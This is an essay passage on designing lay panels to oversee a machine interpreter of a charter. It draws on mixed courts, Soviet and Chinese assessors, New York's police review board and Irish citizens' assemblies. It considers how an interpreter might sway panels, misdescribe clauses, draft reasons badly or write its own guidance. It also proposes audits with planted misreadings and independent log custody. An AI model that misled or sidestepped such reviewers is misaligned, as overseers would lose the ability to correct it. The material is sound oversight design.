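Six lay members do much better than two if the interpreter wins over only a few of them. If it wins over most of them, adding more makes almost no difference, and if it wins over more than roughly 64%, the larger panel does slightly worse. Real members influence each other, so the true figures could be higher or lower. Greater numbers have not been enough elsewhere either, since lay judges in Poland and Córdoba seldom outvoted the professionals despite being in the majority.

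Neither the interpreter a panel checks nor those who side with it should be able to change the panel's composition. In Germany, a prosecutor can ask for a second professional judge in a *Schöffengericht*, and Machura reports a suspicion that some do so because they fear the assessors' influence. With two professionals and two assessors, the assessors can no longer convict on their own.

It would be better to reduce the interpreter's influence before the discussion starts. The German rule that assessors vote first is meant to do this, but it comes too late. On a panel with one professional, the judge makes a proposal before the assessors vote, and most panels never vote formally. In the Polish deliberations, lay judges spoke before they knew the professional's opinion in 40.3% of cases, and they had clear influence in almost 40%. Pomorski calls the similarity between these figures a striking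 coincidence and takes it as support for the idea that the professional's attitude decides whether lay members matter. Judges may also have been more willing to listen when the case was open to doubt. Still, having each assessor first answer alone about the clause, as in the protocol for one ruling, would take little effort.

### Whose file?

Assessors who know only the interpreter's briefing can't easily check it. Among the administrative court members Machura surveyed, 23% had read the case file before the hearing, 28% during it and 10% both. Those who hadn't read it got dissenting opinions accepted less often. Diligent members may both read more and argue better, but a direct effect is also plausible, since it is hard to contradict someone whose facts you can't check.

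Lay assessors' access to the case file is still controversial in the criminal courts. Some opponents fear that lay people would confuse the file with the evidence they heard at trial. Rönnau objects that the file contains the police's version of events, and cites psychological research suggesting that judges who read it tend to hold on to their first, incriminating impression. He argues that assessors who have not read it can correct for this. The courts now let assessors read the accusation and the main facts supporting it, but not the rest of the file.

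Rönnau's argument is a good reason to keep the interpreter's draft ruling and summaries from the assessors at first, because they would have much the same effect as the police file. The assessors should still get the clause itself, both sides' submissions and the earlier rulings that the interpreter relies on, with extracts chosen by someone who does not answer to the interpreter. The two-page digest of a long case would still be selective, but the interpreter under review would not have made the selection.

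### Deliberating apart and signing the reasons

Assessors could also deliberate without the interpreter, as jurors do without the judge, so that it couldn't persuade them in the room. But this would remove a benefit Rönnau sees in mixed courts, where professionals must explain their reasoning in simple terms. He thinks a judge who can't do this has good reason to reconsider the argument. The assessors would also lose a chance to correct their own mistakes, such as missing a technical meaning.

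A compromise would have the assessors meet alone and vote, then question the interpreter and an opposing advocate, and finally vote again with neither of them present. The institution would keep both votes. If the assessors moved towards the interpreter's reading after it pointed them to a definition elsewhere in the charter, they would have a good reason for the change. If they moved but could not name any words that had changed their minds, the first vote would probably be better evidence of what the clause says. Over many cases, the institution could measure how often the interpreter changes a panel's vote, and could include a few cases in which the interpreter deliberately defends a reading that the drafters had ruled out. A panel that changed its vote just as often in those cases would be a weak check on the interpreter.

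A member of the court who was outvoted should not write the reasons for the judgment. One German proposal would have the assessors sign the final judgment. Another would have its main points written down immediately after the deliberation and signed by the assessors, making it harder for an outvoted judge to sabotage the text later. Polish law let every member of the court write a dissenting opinion, so an outvoted professional judge could object openly.

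A charter should probably use both the signed summary and the open dissent, because poorly drafted reasons might do more damage under one than in a German court. If the interpreter drafted the reasons for a decision it had opposed, it might write them narrowly or badly without intending harm. As the main reader of those reasons in later cases, it could then set the decision aside as poorly argued or limited to its facts. A separate drafter, answerable to the lay members, could prevent this.

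Assessors also need permission to disclose some of what happens in deliberation. In Germany, a lay judge who does so commits a crime. That rule protects members from pressure, and it would make sense for a charter to keep individual votes secret too. But an assessor who believed that the interpreter had misdescribed the clause to the panel would need a way to report it to someone outside the panel.

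## People's assessors in the Soviet Union and China

On paper, Soviet lay assessors had protections that German ones lack. Two "people's assessors" sat beside one professional judge in nearly all criminal and civil trials, and each of the three had one vote on the facts, the law and the sentence. The assessors could read the case file before the trial. A member who disagreed could write a dissenting opinion, which sent the case to a higher court. A drafter could copy most of these rules into a charter, but Soviet assessors were still nicknamed "nodders" for going along with the judge.

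### The Soviet design

The Bolsheviks abolished the Russian jury in 1917. They tried panels of several sizes, including one with twelve assessors, and in 1922 settled on one judge and two assessors. *Forms of Lay Participation in Justice in Russia and China* (Gavrilova and Danshin, 2025) reports that this arrangement lasted until the end of the Soviet period and that the procedural codes used the word "judge" for all three members.

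Official Soviet theory held that working people should administer justice themselves, even if they had little schooling. Soviet officials also argued that permanent judges come to think they are infallible, and that judges appointed by a president end up protecting the president's interests. Voters therefore elected both judges and assessors and could recall them. From 1958, workers, farmers, students and soldiers chose the assessors of local courts at meetings where they worked, lived, studied or served. By the early 1970s there were about 600,000 assessors, who normally sat for no more than two weeks a year. The argument against permanent judges applies rather well to a machine that interprets the law permanently, and short service by very many people is a reasonable response to it.

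### Pressure from outside the room

Thaman (2007) writes in *The Nullification of the Russian Jury* that, in practice, the assessors depended entirely on the judge. The party controlled the worker, peasant and housing collectives that selected them. Los (1985) likewise writes in *Myth of Popular Justice Under Communism* that the party nominated assessors in the Soviet Union and Poland, and that their decisions tended to reflect its ideology.

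"Nodders" describes the assessors' reputation, not a measured rate of agreement. The Soviet acquittal rate was about half a percent, according to *Rundown Jury*, a piece of journalism from the International Reporting Project. That figure does not isolate the assessors' influence, because when the evidence was weak, the judge would send the case back to the investigators, and if they found nothing more, it ended without a verdict. Assessors therefore seldom had to choose between an acquittal and a bad conviction.

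Judges also took instructions from party and government officials, a practice known as "telephone law". In a 1988 survey that Thaman cites, 60 of 120 judges said that within the past year a party or government official had suggested how to decide a particular case. Another study estimated that party officials intervened in 10% to 12% of all cases. Elections gave judges little protection because, as Pastukhov shows, party and administrative bodies influenced the choice of candidates and the results. A judge who had heard from the party had a strong reason to make sure the assessors agreed. After Germany invaded in 1941, the Soviet government removed assessors from military tribunals and moved all cases of crimes against the state to those tribunals until the war was over.

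Some scholars have found that assessors had real influence at times, though it did not last. In *Double Whammy*, the legal scholar Xin He cites Sergey Pashin, a former Moscow judge, on the important role assessors played in the early Soviet years, when the state wanted to show that workers held power. *Double Whammy* also cites Peter Solomon's finding that courts under Stalin occasionally gave assessors significant work to reduce backlogs.

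Xin He argues that assessors are weak because professional judges dominate the lay members who deliberate with them, and authoritarian governments control the judges. Where both conditions hold, lay members should have almost no influence. Poland in the 1960s fits this theory poorly. It had an authoritarian government and mixed courts, yet its lay judges clearly influenced many decisions, mostly on sentences, so mixed courts under authoritarian governments are not always a complete facade. Perhaps Polish officials cared less about ordinary sentences, or controlled their judges less tightly.

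### A month in a Chinese court

Communist China borrowed the Soviet model. Xin He spent a month in 2012 at a district court in Shaanxi, in western China, planning to watch assessors deliberate. Few deliberations took place, so he interviewed the eleven assessors who came to the court that month, along with eight judges and the official who ran the assessor programme. He then telephoned judges in eleven other parts of the country to check whether the court was unusual. The table compares the national rules with what he found in Shaanxi.

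| The rule | The practice |
|---|---|
| Courts pick assessors for each case at random | Judges asked for assessors who were available and cooperative |
| Assessors have the same rights as judges | They could not see the case file |
| The panel deliberates and decides by majority | Clerks wrote the minutes, often with the word "agreed" for the assessors, who sometimes signed after the court had announced its judgment |
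| An assessor who dissents can ask the court's president to consider referring the case upwards | One assessor suspected corruption but did not report it, because he wanted to keep his appointment |

The judges and assessors could recall only three challenges to a judge. In a 1991 dispute over a coal shipment, an assessor disagreed with the head of the tribunal, but the decision followed the head's opinion. In a dispute over a flat, two assessors formally outvoted the judge, who later told one of them that "the court leader" did not agree. The assessors learned from the litigants that the judge's view had prevailed. In the third case, an assessor found an opinion in the minutes that he had never expressed. He pointed this out but signed anyway because he did not want to embarrass a young judge.

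Assessors sometimes helped settle civil disputes, and one persuaded a judge to suspend the sentence of a taxi driver who had fatally injured a beggar. Xin He thinks the judge agreed partly because jailing the driver, who had a baby, would have caused the court more trouble.

A lease dispute shows why a judge might keep assessors away from a decision. A township government had ended a tenant's lease because it preferred another tenant, and the head of the township had spoken to the court's president. Two assessors, who knew nothing of this, insisted that the government had broken the contract. The judge dismissed their view because they understood neither the law of breach nor the politics. She may have been right about the law, since the lease was partly unlawful and the tenant had stopped paying rent. But the assessors' ignorance of the politics helped if the aim was to find out what the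 contract required. Reviewers who don't know what a machine interpreter's owners want might be useful for the same reason.

This evidence comes mainly from interviews in one poor court, and Xin He accepts that interviewees may have overgeneralised from their own experience. Courts in some other provinces, including Jiangsu and Guangdong, held formal deliberations more often. They also kept control in other ways. One court in Hainan seated a single assessor with two judges, so that the judges always had a majority. One in Guangdong let four assessors sit with a judge when it expected a difficult litigant to protest. It did this in fewer than ten of its more than 10,000 cases a year.

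### Reforms that kept the judges in charge

Wang and Fukurai (2015), in *China's Lay Participation in the Justice System*, report that before 2004 some Chinese courts re-employed the same people as assessors for years, and sometimes decades. These courts recruited pensioners and unemployed people, who in effect became full-time staff. A 2004 reform therefore required courts to choose assessors at random for each case.

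In the Shaanxi court in 2011, assessors sat in an average of 17 cases each, but one sat in 139. This could happen without judges planning it, because many assessors had jobs and families, the fee was small, and hearings could not start without a full panel. The official who telephoned assessors stopped calling those who had been unavailable a couple of times. But assessors also knew that they would get less work if they were seen as difficult, and one who insisted on hearing the reasons for decisions said that the court called her less often.

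China made another attempt to reform its people's assessor system with a 2018 law, whose main changes Gavrilova and Danshin describe. Assessors serve a single five-year term, and a later rule limits each of them to thirty cases a year. The law also created two kinds of panel. On a panel of one judge and two assessors, everyone votes on both fact and law. On a panel of three judges and four assessors, the assessors may speak on any question but vote only on the facts. The larger panels hear the most serious criminal cases and disputes with wide social consequences, such as those over land seizures and food safety.

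So the four assessors, who could outvote the judges, do not vote on questions of law. The larger panels heard just over 23,000 of the roughly 11.7 million cases that courts decided with assessors from 2018 to 2022, or about one in 500. But these are the cases whose results the government is most likely to care about.

Gavrilova and Danshin think the reform has already improved the courts' work. The official figures they give count assessors and cases, so they can't show whether anyone dissented or changed a decision. Independent evidence about the law's effects seems scarce. If courts obey the thirty-case limit, it should at least prevent another assessor from sitting in 139 cases a year, but they did not obey the earlier rule on random selection.

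A charter that copied the larger panel would have the same weakness as Chapman's proposal for American juries, because the lay members would have to accept the interpreter's reading of the surveillance clause. Somebody would also have to decide which questions are factual, a difficulty Xin He raised when the Chinese courts first announced the idea. For example, "Is automated scanning a search?" could be a question about what the software does or what the charter means.

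### Russia gives up its assessors

Russia tried a more thorough change, in which lay people deliberated separately from the judge. Plotkin's *The Jury Trial in Russia* describes how, from 1 November 1993, defendants in serious cases in some regions could choose between twelve jurors and the old panel of a judge and two assessors. Juries reached most of the country by 2004, when Russia abolished the last assessors. The International Reporting Project reported that acquittals had risen to about 20% by 1997. This figure presumably covers only jury trials, because only nine regions had juries at the time.

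Judges and prosecutors then found other ways to limit the juries. Thaman reports that investigators avoided jury trials by choosing lesser charges, such as inflicting serious injuries that caused death instead of aggravated murder. Prosecutors could appeal acquittals, and the Supreme Court reversed the great majority of those that reached it. It could do so for procedural errors that nobody had objected to at trial, and Thaman thinks that judges and prosecutors could deliberately introduce errors as insurance against an acquittal. The jurors' written answers to detailed questions made reversal easier, since a badly worded question was itself a ground for it. Separate questions help an auditor learn what a panel thought, but they also give a hostile court more grounds for reversal.

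*Lay Adjudication in Europe* (Jackson and Kovalev, 2016) attributes part of the Russian jury's trouble to legal professionals' lack of respect for lay judgment. A 2016 law cut juries from twelve members to eight or six, depending on the court, but also widened the range of cases they can hear. The Russian experience suggests that separating lay members from the judge makes them more independent, but that this helps little if the officials they check can choose their cases and undo their verdicts.

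### Signs of a facade

An auditor who suspected that a charter's lay panels were a facade could learn little from how often they disagreed with the interpreter. If the interpreter misread the charter in one ruling in a thousand, a perfect panel would object to 0.1% of rulings, but so would a useless panel that objected at random at the same rate. If the auditor secretly added fifty deliberate misreadings, the perfect panel would object to all fifty and the useless one probably to none. The Chinese assessors' advice was most welcome when it made the judge's job easier, and a panel may likewise feel free to object only when nobody important minds. The auditor should therefore include some misreadings that powerful people would welcome.

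What happens after a panel objects matters more. In the coal and flat disputes, the assessors' disagreement made no difference to the outcome. Overruling a panel is sometimes right, and the judge in the flat dispute had some reason to distrust one assessor's vote because she was a friend of the defendant. The judge could have asked for a new panel without her, but the decision was changed without the panel's knowledge. An auditor should therefore check whether someone independent of the interpreter answers each objection openly and with reasons. If a court reverses most of the acquittals it sees, it may be hostile to juries, or prosecutors may be appealing only the weakest acquittals. Comparing these figures with the reversals of convictions would help show which.

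Appointments can look suspicious for innocent reasons. The Shaanxi court, for example, needed people who would turn up. A diverse roster can also be misleading. Official figures in Gavrilova and Danshin show that 46% of China's assessors are women and 22% are peasants or self-employed, but these figures would be the same if a few reliable people heard most of the cases. The auditor should count the cases each member hears and check whether members who object get fewer cases afterwards.

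Soviet assessors could read the file and still went along with the judge, so access to documents is not enough to make a panel independent. Lack of access doesn't prove that a panel is a facade either, because German courts have a serious argument for keeping the police file from assessors. A better sign of independence is whether members can get the documents they need without asking the interpreter for them.

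Soviet courts recorded dissenting opinions but did not publish them, which hid disagreement from the public. Secrecy can also protect members from pressure, as it does in German mixed courts, so a charter could require publishing the number of objections and the reasons for them without the members' names. Each member should write their own reasons before seeing any minutes, because in Shaanxi a clerk usually wrote the record of what the assessors thought.

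## Civilian review boards over police

A Chinese court clerk could record opinions the assessors had never expressed, because the court kept the record. Civilian review boards, which examine complaints against police officers, usually sit outside the police and record their own findings. But the police write the rules officers must follow, film most encounters and keep the files, so a board can judge little without their help. Whoever operated a machine interpreter would probably have similar control over the logs of its rulings.

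Civilian review boards also mainly judge whether officers followed the rules. A man may be furious that an officer searched him, but the board has to decide whether the rules allowed the search.

### Investigating, reviewing and auditing

Boards differ mainly in where they get their evidence. Some investigate complaints themselves. New York's Civilian Complaint Review Board, which describes itself as the largest police oversight body in the United States, has a staff of more than 200 that interviews complainants and officers and requests footage and documents from the police.

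Other boards review what the department's own investigators have found. The *2nd Quarterly Report 2026* (2026) of the Board of Police Commissioners in Springfield, Massachusetts, lists only one item of evidence for a case about a possible breach of police rules. That item is an "IIU Report", apparently written by the department's internal investigators. The board sent the case to a hearing. If the investigators had overlooked a witness, the board would have had no obvious way to find out.

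An auditor looks for patterns across many cases. In New Orleans, the police monitor's annual report analyses the department's use of force, misconduct, complaints and discipline (Office of the Independent Police Monitor, *Monthly Community Report*, 2026). An auditor can also examine conduct that nobody has complained about, which for an interpreter would include the popular fraud ruling.

### From complaint to penalty in New York

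The New York board has fifteen members. The mayor and the city council choose five each, the police commissioner chooses three, and the public advocate, an elected city official, chooses one. The mayor and the council's speaker jointly appoint the chair. The commissioner's three must have worked in law enforcement, and no other member may have. CCRB's *Annual Report 2025* describes the appointment procedure.

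After an investigation, the staff recommend a finding on each allegation. A panel of three members then votes, normally one chosen by the mayor, one by the council and one by the commissioner. The panel substantiates an allegation if it is more likely than not that the conduct happened and was improper. If the conduct happened but the law or the Patrol Guide, the department's rule book, allowed it, the panel does not substantiate the allegation and records it as "within NYPD guidelines". If the conduct did not happen as described, the panel records the allegation as "unfounded".

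The panel then applies the department's published penalty guidelines, known as the matrix, which assign a number of penalty days to each kind of misconduct. Members add up the days, and a total below one leads to training. A total of eleven or more leads to formal charges, which the board's own lawyers usually prosecute before a police department trial judge. In 2025 the board substantiated allegations against more than 1,750 officers and departed from the matrix in only nine cases.

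The board can only recommend a penalty. The police commissioner makes the final decision and can also reject a trial verdict. Amendments that New York voters approved in 2019 require the commissioner to send the board a letter explaining any penalty lighter than the one it recommended.

### What the figures measure

The figures below come from the January and July issues of CCRB's *Executive Director's Monthly Report* (2026).

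| | 2024 | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 5,664 | 5,623 | 2,848 |
| Cases closed | 6,379 | 5,716 | 2,566 |
| Cases fully investigated | 2,551 | 2,073 | 905 |
| Investigated cases substantiated | 908 (36%) | 990 (48%) | 392 (43%) |
| Commissioner imposed the recommended discipline or more | 30% | 84% | 91% |

The board fully investigated little more than a third of the cases it closed in 2025. In most of the others it could not get a statement from the complainant, or the complainant had a lawsuit pending.

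The share of investigated cases that the board substantiated rose from 36% in 2024 to 48% in 2025, but the share of individual allegations that it substantiated was 21% in both years. A case counts as substantiated if the board upholds even one allegation in it, and the average investigated case contained 5.9 allegations in 2024 and 7.2 in 2025. Much of the rise probably came from this increase in allegations per case rather than from worse policing or a harsher board. Anyone who publishes the error rate that a panel finds for an interpreter would have to decide whether to count rulings or the separate points in each ruling, because the two rates could change differently.

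The board's findings on force show most clearly that it can separate the rules from a complainant's anger. In 2025 it substantiated 6% of the 3,899 force allegations it fully investigated and found 56% "within guidelines", meaning that the officer had used the force but the rules permitted it. For abuse of authority, which includes improper searches, it substantiated 27%. This is some evidence that civilians with a rule book, a professional staff and video can apply rules rather than just report what they dislike. However, nobody outside the process has checked whether these findings are correct, and most of them began as staff recommendations.

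The figures do not show whether the board makes officers behave better. Complaints hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, although discipline became far more likely. A year may be too short for officers to adjust, and the number of complaints depends on how many people know the board exists. Comparisons with other cities could help, but a city may create a board because its police were already in trouble, which would make the board look ineffective.

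### Whose footage?

In the ten years before New York's police widely used body cameras, the board closed 52% of cases because it had trouble establishing the facts. By 2024 that had fallen to 22%, Newsday reports. The share of officers it could not identify fell from 21% to 12%. Other things changed over those years, but the cameras are the most likely cause, since without video the board often has only an officer's word against a complainant's.

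The board now obtains body-camera footage in 93% of its full investigations, but it has to request the footage from the police department. At the end of June 2026, 137 requests were outstanding, 26 of them for at least ninety days. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit on the Timeliness of Civilian Complaint Review Board's Investigations* recommended that the board and the department formally agree on deadlines for producing evidence.

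A review board can be given a new power without access to the records it needs to use it. In 2021 the city council made clear that the board could investigate racial profiling and other biased policing. Its investigators needed records that the police department had never shared with them, such as an officer's earlier profiling complaints and a year of stop reports. The department began to supply these in 2023, after the two sides negotiated a data-sharing agreement.

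### How a finding comes to nothing

The commissioner followed the board's recommendations in 56% of cases in 2023, 30% in 2024 and 84% in 2025. State law generally gives the city eighteen months from an incident to start disciplinary proceedings, and the department had been dropping cases that it thought had arrived too close to the deadline, including 890 in 2024. According to CCRB's *2025 Semi-Annual Report*, 337 of these had reached the department with more than two months left. The agreement rate rose after Commissioner Jessica Tisch ended the practice in 2025, so the increase doesn't show that the board's judgment improved.

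The board calls the dismissals arbitrary. The New York City Comptroller (2025) partly blames the board, because more than half of its full investigations were prolonged. Both criticisms seem right. Late footage also slows investigations, so the department may have caused part of the delay it then cited as a reason for dropping cases.

The board's own members now cause much of the delay. At the end of June 2026, 1,838 of its 3,210 open cases had been investigated and were waiting for a panel's vote. More than a fifth of the active cases concerned incidents at least a year old. The board has asked for more members and investigators. In 2025 it had too few investigators and closed some types of complaint without a full investigation. The office of the inspector general who oversees the New York police had a third of its former staff in May 2026 (Streetsblog NYC's *Civilian Complaint Review Board*).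 In October the mayor promised $2.6 million to triple the staff who oversee misconduct investigations (Police1's *N.Y. mayor orders NYPD to review use of force policy*).

A high agreement rate can also hide light penalties. In 2025 the department decided 283 cases in which the board had recommended charges, the most serious category, and no officer lost their job. The department disciplined 245 officers, of whom 97 received only training. Just 15 lost more than ten days through suspension or forfeited holiday, although the matrix reserves charges for misconduct that warrants at least eleven penalty days. The official agreement rate for these cases was still 77%, apparently because it counts plea deals as agreement. The board's lawyers negotiate those deals, so the commissioner isn't solely responsible for the leniency.

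An officer can also leave the force before the board finishes a case. In March 2024, 19-year-old Win Rozario called the police to his home in Queens during a psychotic episode. He picked up a pair of scissors and repeatedly advanced on the officers, who tasered him twice and shot him five times. The board brought misconduct charges against two officers. One, Salvatore Alongi, retired on a disability pension in May 2026, which effectively ended the case against him, according to Hindustan Times' *Mamdani Unveils New York Police Reforms on Use of Force*. The department had not told the board that he was being assessed for retirement. Tisch blamed "human error" and apologised, according to AP's *Mamdani orders review of NYPD's use-of-force policies as progressives call for greater*. The department has since introduced a system to alert the board in such cases.

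Appointments are another weakness. The mayor chooses a third of the members and also decides whether to keep the police commissioner. A mayor who wanted a quiet board could appoint quiet people or leave posts empty. Acting chairs ran the New York board through the first half of 2026. In July, Mayor Zohran Mamdani named as chair Jennifer Jones Austin, a lawyer who heads an anti-poverty charity, while under pressure from the left to reform policing (Kim and Max (2026), in *Mayor Mamdani taps veteran Black leader to head NYPD watchdog*). Nothing suggests she is a poor choice, but officers who already distrust the board may see her appointment as political.

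### Split-second decisions

Police officers often object that civilians can replay a video ten times before judging a decision that an officer made in a second. The *2025 Annual Report on CCRB* by the NYC PBA, the union for the city's rank-and-file officers, describes the board's investigators as underpaid amateurs, many of whom know nothing about law or policing. The union wants board members to train in the kinds of situations officers face every day. It also objects that the board rejected only 5% of its investigators' recommendations in 2025, and concludes that members exercise little judgment of their own.

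The union's own table weakens the charge that the board is biased against officers. The board rejected 474 (18%) of the 2,642 findings that investigators recommended against officers, but only 12 of their 7,637 recommendations in officers' favor. When the board disagreed with investigators, it sided with the officer 98% of the time. This may be because investigators are too harsh, or because the commissioner's nominee on each panel persuades the other two members.

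Misusing a body camera, failing to hand over a business card and using discourteous language made up 42% of the board's findings against rank-and-file officers in 2025. The union calls these minor technicalities and argues that officers sometimes switch a camera on late for their own safety. It may be right that such cases take up too much of the board's time. But a decision not to hand over a card is rarely made in a split second, and a civilian can judge it as well as a police officer can.

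The objection is stronger for shootings. State prosecutors concluded that the officers who killed Rozario had met the legal standard for self-defence. The board charged them anyway, against the findings of its own staff, according to *Mayor Mamdani orders review of NYPD use of force policies* (Warren, 2026). The prosecutors and the board were applying different rules, so both could be right. But Rozario was young, ill and had asked for help, and sympathy for him could have influenced the members, though the vote to bring charges does not show whether it did.

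Training in realistic scenarios seems a reasonable request if someone other than the police union designs it, but it would not settle whether lay members misjudge fast decisions. A better test would show the same footage separately to lay members and experienced officers, without telling either group how the encounter ended, and compare their findings.

### Reviewing an interpreter

New York's experience suggests that reviewers of an interpreter should not have to ask its operator for the record. The interpreter's system could immediately send an independent custodian a copy of each ruling and everything it consulted. The custodian should also keep the version of the interpreter that made the ruling. Otherwise the operator could replace that version during a review, leaving the reviewers where the board was after Alongi retired.

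A police board cannot rerun an arrest, but keeping the old version would also let reviewers put the same case to it again, with the pensioners replaced by the tax office, and see whether the ruling changed.

A published standard is harder to copy, because a charter's clauses are seldom as concrete as a Patrol Guide rule like "offer a business card". A charter could add some concrete duties, such as requiring the interpreter to quote the clause it relies on. Lay reviewers could check these easily, but they might then spend most of their time on them, as the union says the New York board does.

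The greater danger is that the interpreter would write its own guidance. Police departments write their own manuals, and when Mamdani wanted a new policy on force, he ordered the department to review it. If the interpreter's guidance included the exception for grave need from the fraud ruling, a board would find the tax search "within guidelines", as the New York board does with most of the force it examines. Reviewers should therefore check the guidance itself against the charter.

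The commissioner's duty to explain lighter penalties is worth adopting, with a deadline. The explanations did not prevent the 890 dismissals in 2024, because the same stock reason was given for all of them. An interpreter could easily produce a fluent answer to every objection, so the charter should require each answer to address the words that the reviewers cited, and somebody independent should judge whether it does. In New York, delay helps the officer because the case ends when time runs out. A charter could reverse this by suspending a disputed ruling if the operator withholds records or misses the deadline, unless the ruling protects someone from immediate harm.

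Cameras helped the New York board mainly by establishing what had happened. An interpreter's logs would show almost perfectly what it had ruled, but reviewers would seldom disagree about that. They would disagree about what the charter means, which logs cannot settle. Punishing an interpreter would also not have the same effect as punishing an officer. An officer who loses ten days' holiday may act differently next time, and so may colleagues who hear about it. A finding against an interpreter achieves nothing unless somebody has the power to correct its reading in every later case. In New York, the head of the department under review has the comparable power to decide penalties.

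## Citizens' assemblies and constitutional juries

A review board must apply existing rules when it decides whether an official broke one, while a citizens' assembly can recommend changing them. Irish assemblies have spent several weekends on a few lines of the country's constitution, far longer than most juries spend on a case. But parliament asked them to consider changes to the text, whereas a charter panel would have to interpret the text as written.

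### From the lot to the ballot

Members drawn by lot need time to study a subject before they vote on it. The Irish assembly on abortion spent four weekends hearing and discussing evidence. According to the Citizens' Assembly (2017), members used a fifth weekend to agree which issues to vote on, settle the ballot wording and cast their votes.

Some of the best evidence on how such study and discussion affect people's opinions comes from deliberative polls, a method associated with the American political scientist James Fishkin. Researchers survey a random sample, invite the same people to a weekend of discussion and survey them again. *Deliberative democracy and the countermajoritarian problem* (Ghosh, 2006) describes the first one, held in Britain in 1994 on crime. The share who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to prevent crime fell from 57% to 38%. Participants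 also did significantly better on questions about the British legal system. So people can learn legal facts quickly, as a charter panel would have to, but the poll does not show that they can set their wishes aside.

In a 2001 poll on reconciliation between indigenous and other Australians, small groups that included indigenous people moved further towards positions sympathetic to them than groups that did not. This effect is a good reason to mix groups that are deciding what the law should be. It is more worrying when groups are interpreting a clause, because one that happened to include a defrauded pensioner might interpret the surveillance clause differently from another group.

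Discussion can also make a group's judgment worse. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points to experiments in which people kept quiet about what they knew because others seemed confident, and groups ended up with a more extreme version of the majority's first opinion. Fishkin has not found this systematically in his polls. Sunstein suggests that balanced reading material and trained moderators help, and that participants feel less pressure because they fill in questionnaires alone and do not vote as a group. A charter panel could adopt all of these measures at little expense.

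### Ireland and the Eighth Amendment

Article 40.3.3, which the Eighth Amendment added to the Irish constitution, equated the right to life of the unborn with that of the mother, according to TheJournal.ie's *Citizens' Assembly publishes additional recommendations on the Eighth Amendment* (2017). The Irish parliament, the Oireachtas, set up an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair, the judge Mary Laffoy, to consider the article. Politicians also used the assembly to postpone a decision. In October 2016, when a member of parliament proposed a bill to repeal the amendment, the health minister moved to delay it until the assembly had reported, according to the Oireachtas' *Thirty-fifth Amendment of the Constitution (Repeal of the Eighth Amendment) Bill 2016* (2016).

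On 22 and 23 April 2017, the members voted on a series of questions, each of which depended on the answer to the one before:

1. Should the constitution keep Article 40.3.3 in full? Members voted against by 79 to 12, as reported in The Irish Times' *Assembly votes to mandate Oireachtas to legislate for abortion*.
2. Should voters simply delete the article, or replace or amend it? A majority preferred to replace or amend it.
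3. What should the constitution say instead? According to TheJournal.ie, 57% chose a provision leaving the matter to parliament over one that directly addressed abortion and the rights of the unborn and of pregnant women.
4. When should parliament make abortion lawful? On this ballot, 64% supported abortion without restriction as to reasons.

Members could question the draft ballots and ask for changes. The last vote ran late after a series of amendments to the wording and structure, according to The University Times' *Citizens' Assembly Overwhelming Endorses Dramatic Increase in Abortion Access* (2017). The third ballot indirectly concerned interpretation. Members wanted the new provision "for the avoidance of doubt", according to the report, quoted by Donegal Woman (2017). newDemocracy's *Citizens' Assembly abortion voting more nuanced than it first appeared* (2017) describes the provision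 as giving parliament exclusive power to make laws on abortion. Members seem to have been trying to leave judges less to interpret.

A parliamentary committee agreed by 15 votes to 3 that the constitution should not keep the article in full (The Irish Times' *Eighth Amendment committee accepts Citizens' Assembly vote*). In the 2018 referendum, 66% of voters approved the change, which let parliament legislate on abortion. I-CONnect's *The future for citizens' assemblies in Ireland* calls the match between this figure and the assembly's 64% a "striking correlation", but the 64% voted for abortion without restriction as to reasons, and a person could support the referendum change without supporting that.

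In the first ballot, which is a better comparison, 13% of the assembly wanted to keep the article in full, against 16% of the public in a newspaper poll the month before. Such agreement is reassuring in a body that advises on what a constitution should say. But if a panel interpreting a charter matched opinion polls this closely, an auditor should suspect that its members were voting for what they wanted the charter to say.

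### Words the assembly did not choose

The Irish government lost two referendums in 2024 that followed a separate assembly on gender equality, which reported in 2021. The assembly's targets included Article 41.2, which requires the state to "endeavour to ensure" that economic necessity does not oblige mothers to take jobs and neglect their duties in the home. According to Verfassungsblog (2024), the article had never given women useful economic support, and Irish courts had called its wording weak. The assembly voted for gender-neutral language and for stronger state duties to support care in families and in wider society.

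The government's replacement was gender-neutral, but it covered only the care that family members give each other, which the state would "strive to support", hardly a stronger promise than "endeavour". A second proposal would have widened the constitution's idea of the family beyond marriage to include "other durable relationships". CIVICUS's *The referendums failed* reports that the wording departed from what both the assembly and a parliamentary committee had proposed, and that the government left six weeks to explain it. Voters rejected the family amendment by 67.7% and the care amendment by 73.9%, on a turnout of 44.4% (Mehr Demokratie's *No in referendums on gender equality*).

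The results cannot show whether voters would have accepted the assembly's own version, since some may have found the new text too weak and others may have wanted no change. But the assembly never endorsed the words that voters rejected, so the defeat is poor evidence about its judgment. If an interpreter's operator could rewrite a panel's conclusion before acting on it, the public might likewise blame the panel for something it had not said.

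An assembly's proposal can also fail in a referendum. In 2004 an assembly of 160 citizens in the Canadian province of British Columbia recommended a new voting system. Nearly 58% of voters supported it in a referendum the next year, but the government had set a threshold of 60%. In a second referendum in 2009, support fell to about 39%.

### Changing the text instead of misreading it

The Irish members studied Article 40.3.3 closely, but their votes do not show how well they understood it. The question on the Citizens' Assembly's *Ballot 1* was whether the constitution should retain the article in full. A member who understood the article and one who had badly misread it could both vote against retaining it because they disliked it.

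No government seems to have asked an assembly drawn by lot to interpret an existing constitution. The closest proposal may be one by the legal scholar Ethan Leib, which Ghosh describes. American judges sometimes appeal to the nation's traditions when they decide whether the Constitution protects a right. Leib suggests that the Supreme Court could have used a deliberative poll to learn about those traditions before deciding whether to overturn *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986), in which it had refused to strike down laws against sodomy. The citizens would have supplied one piece of evidence, and the judges would still have decided whether to hold the poll and how to interpret the Constitution.

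A charter's drafters could still learn from the Irish process, which let voters who disliked the Eighth Amendment change it openly, without any court having to pretend that it meant something else. An assembly reviewing the fraud ruling could vote first on whether the surveillance clause allows the scan, then on whether it should. If members decided that the clause doesn't allow the scan but should, the institution could strike down the ruling and put an amendment to the voters. Members who wanted the scan might read the clause more honestly if they knew that an amendment was possible. Researchers could test this guess fairly easily by telling only some panels about that option.

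### Juries for constitutional cases

Several scholars want citizens drawn by lot to decide constitutional cases. Ghosh, who writes about Australia, starts from the usual defence of judicial review, the power of courts to strike down laws that violate a constitution. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Judicial review makes most sense if voters do not think carefully about justice. If they did, politicians who answered to them would seldom trample on people's rights.
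2. Voters mostly do not think carefully. In a deliberative poll before the 1997 British election, support for the Liberal Democrats rose by 22 points, which should not happen if people have already considered their vote.
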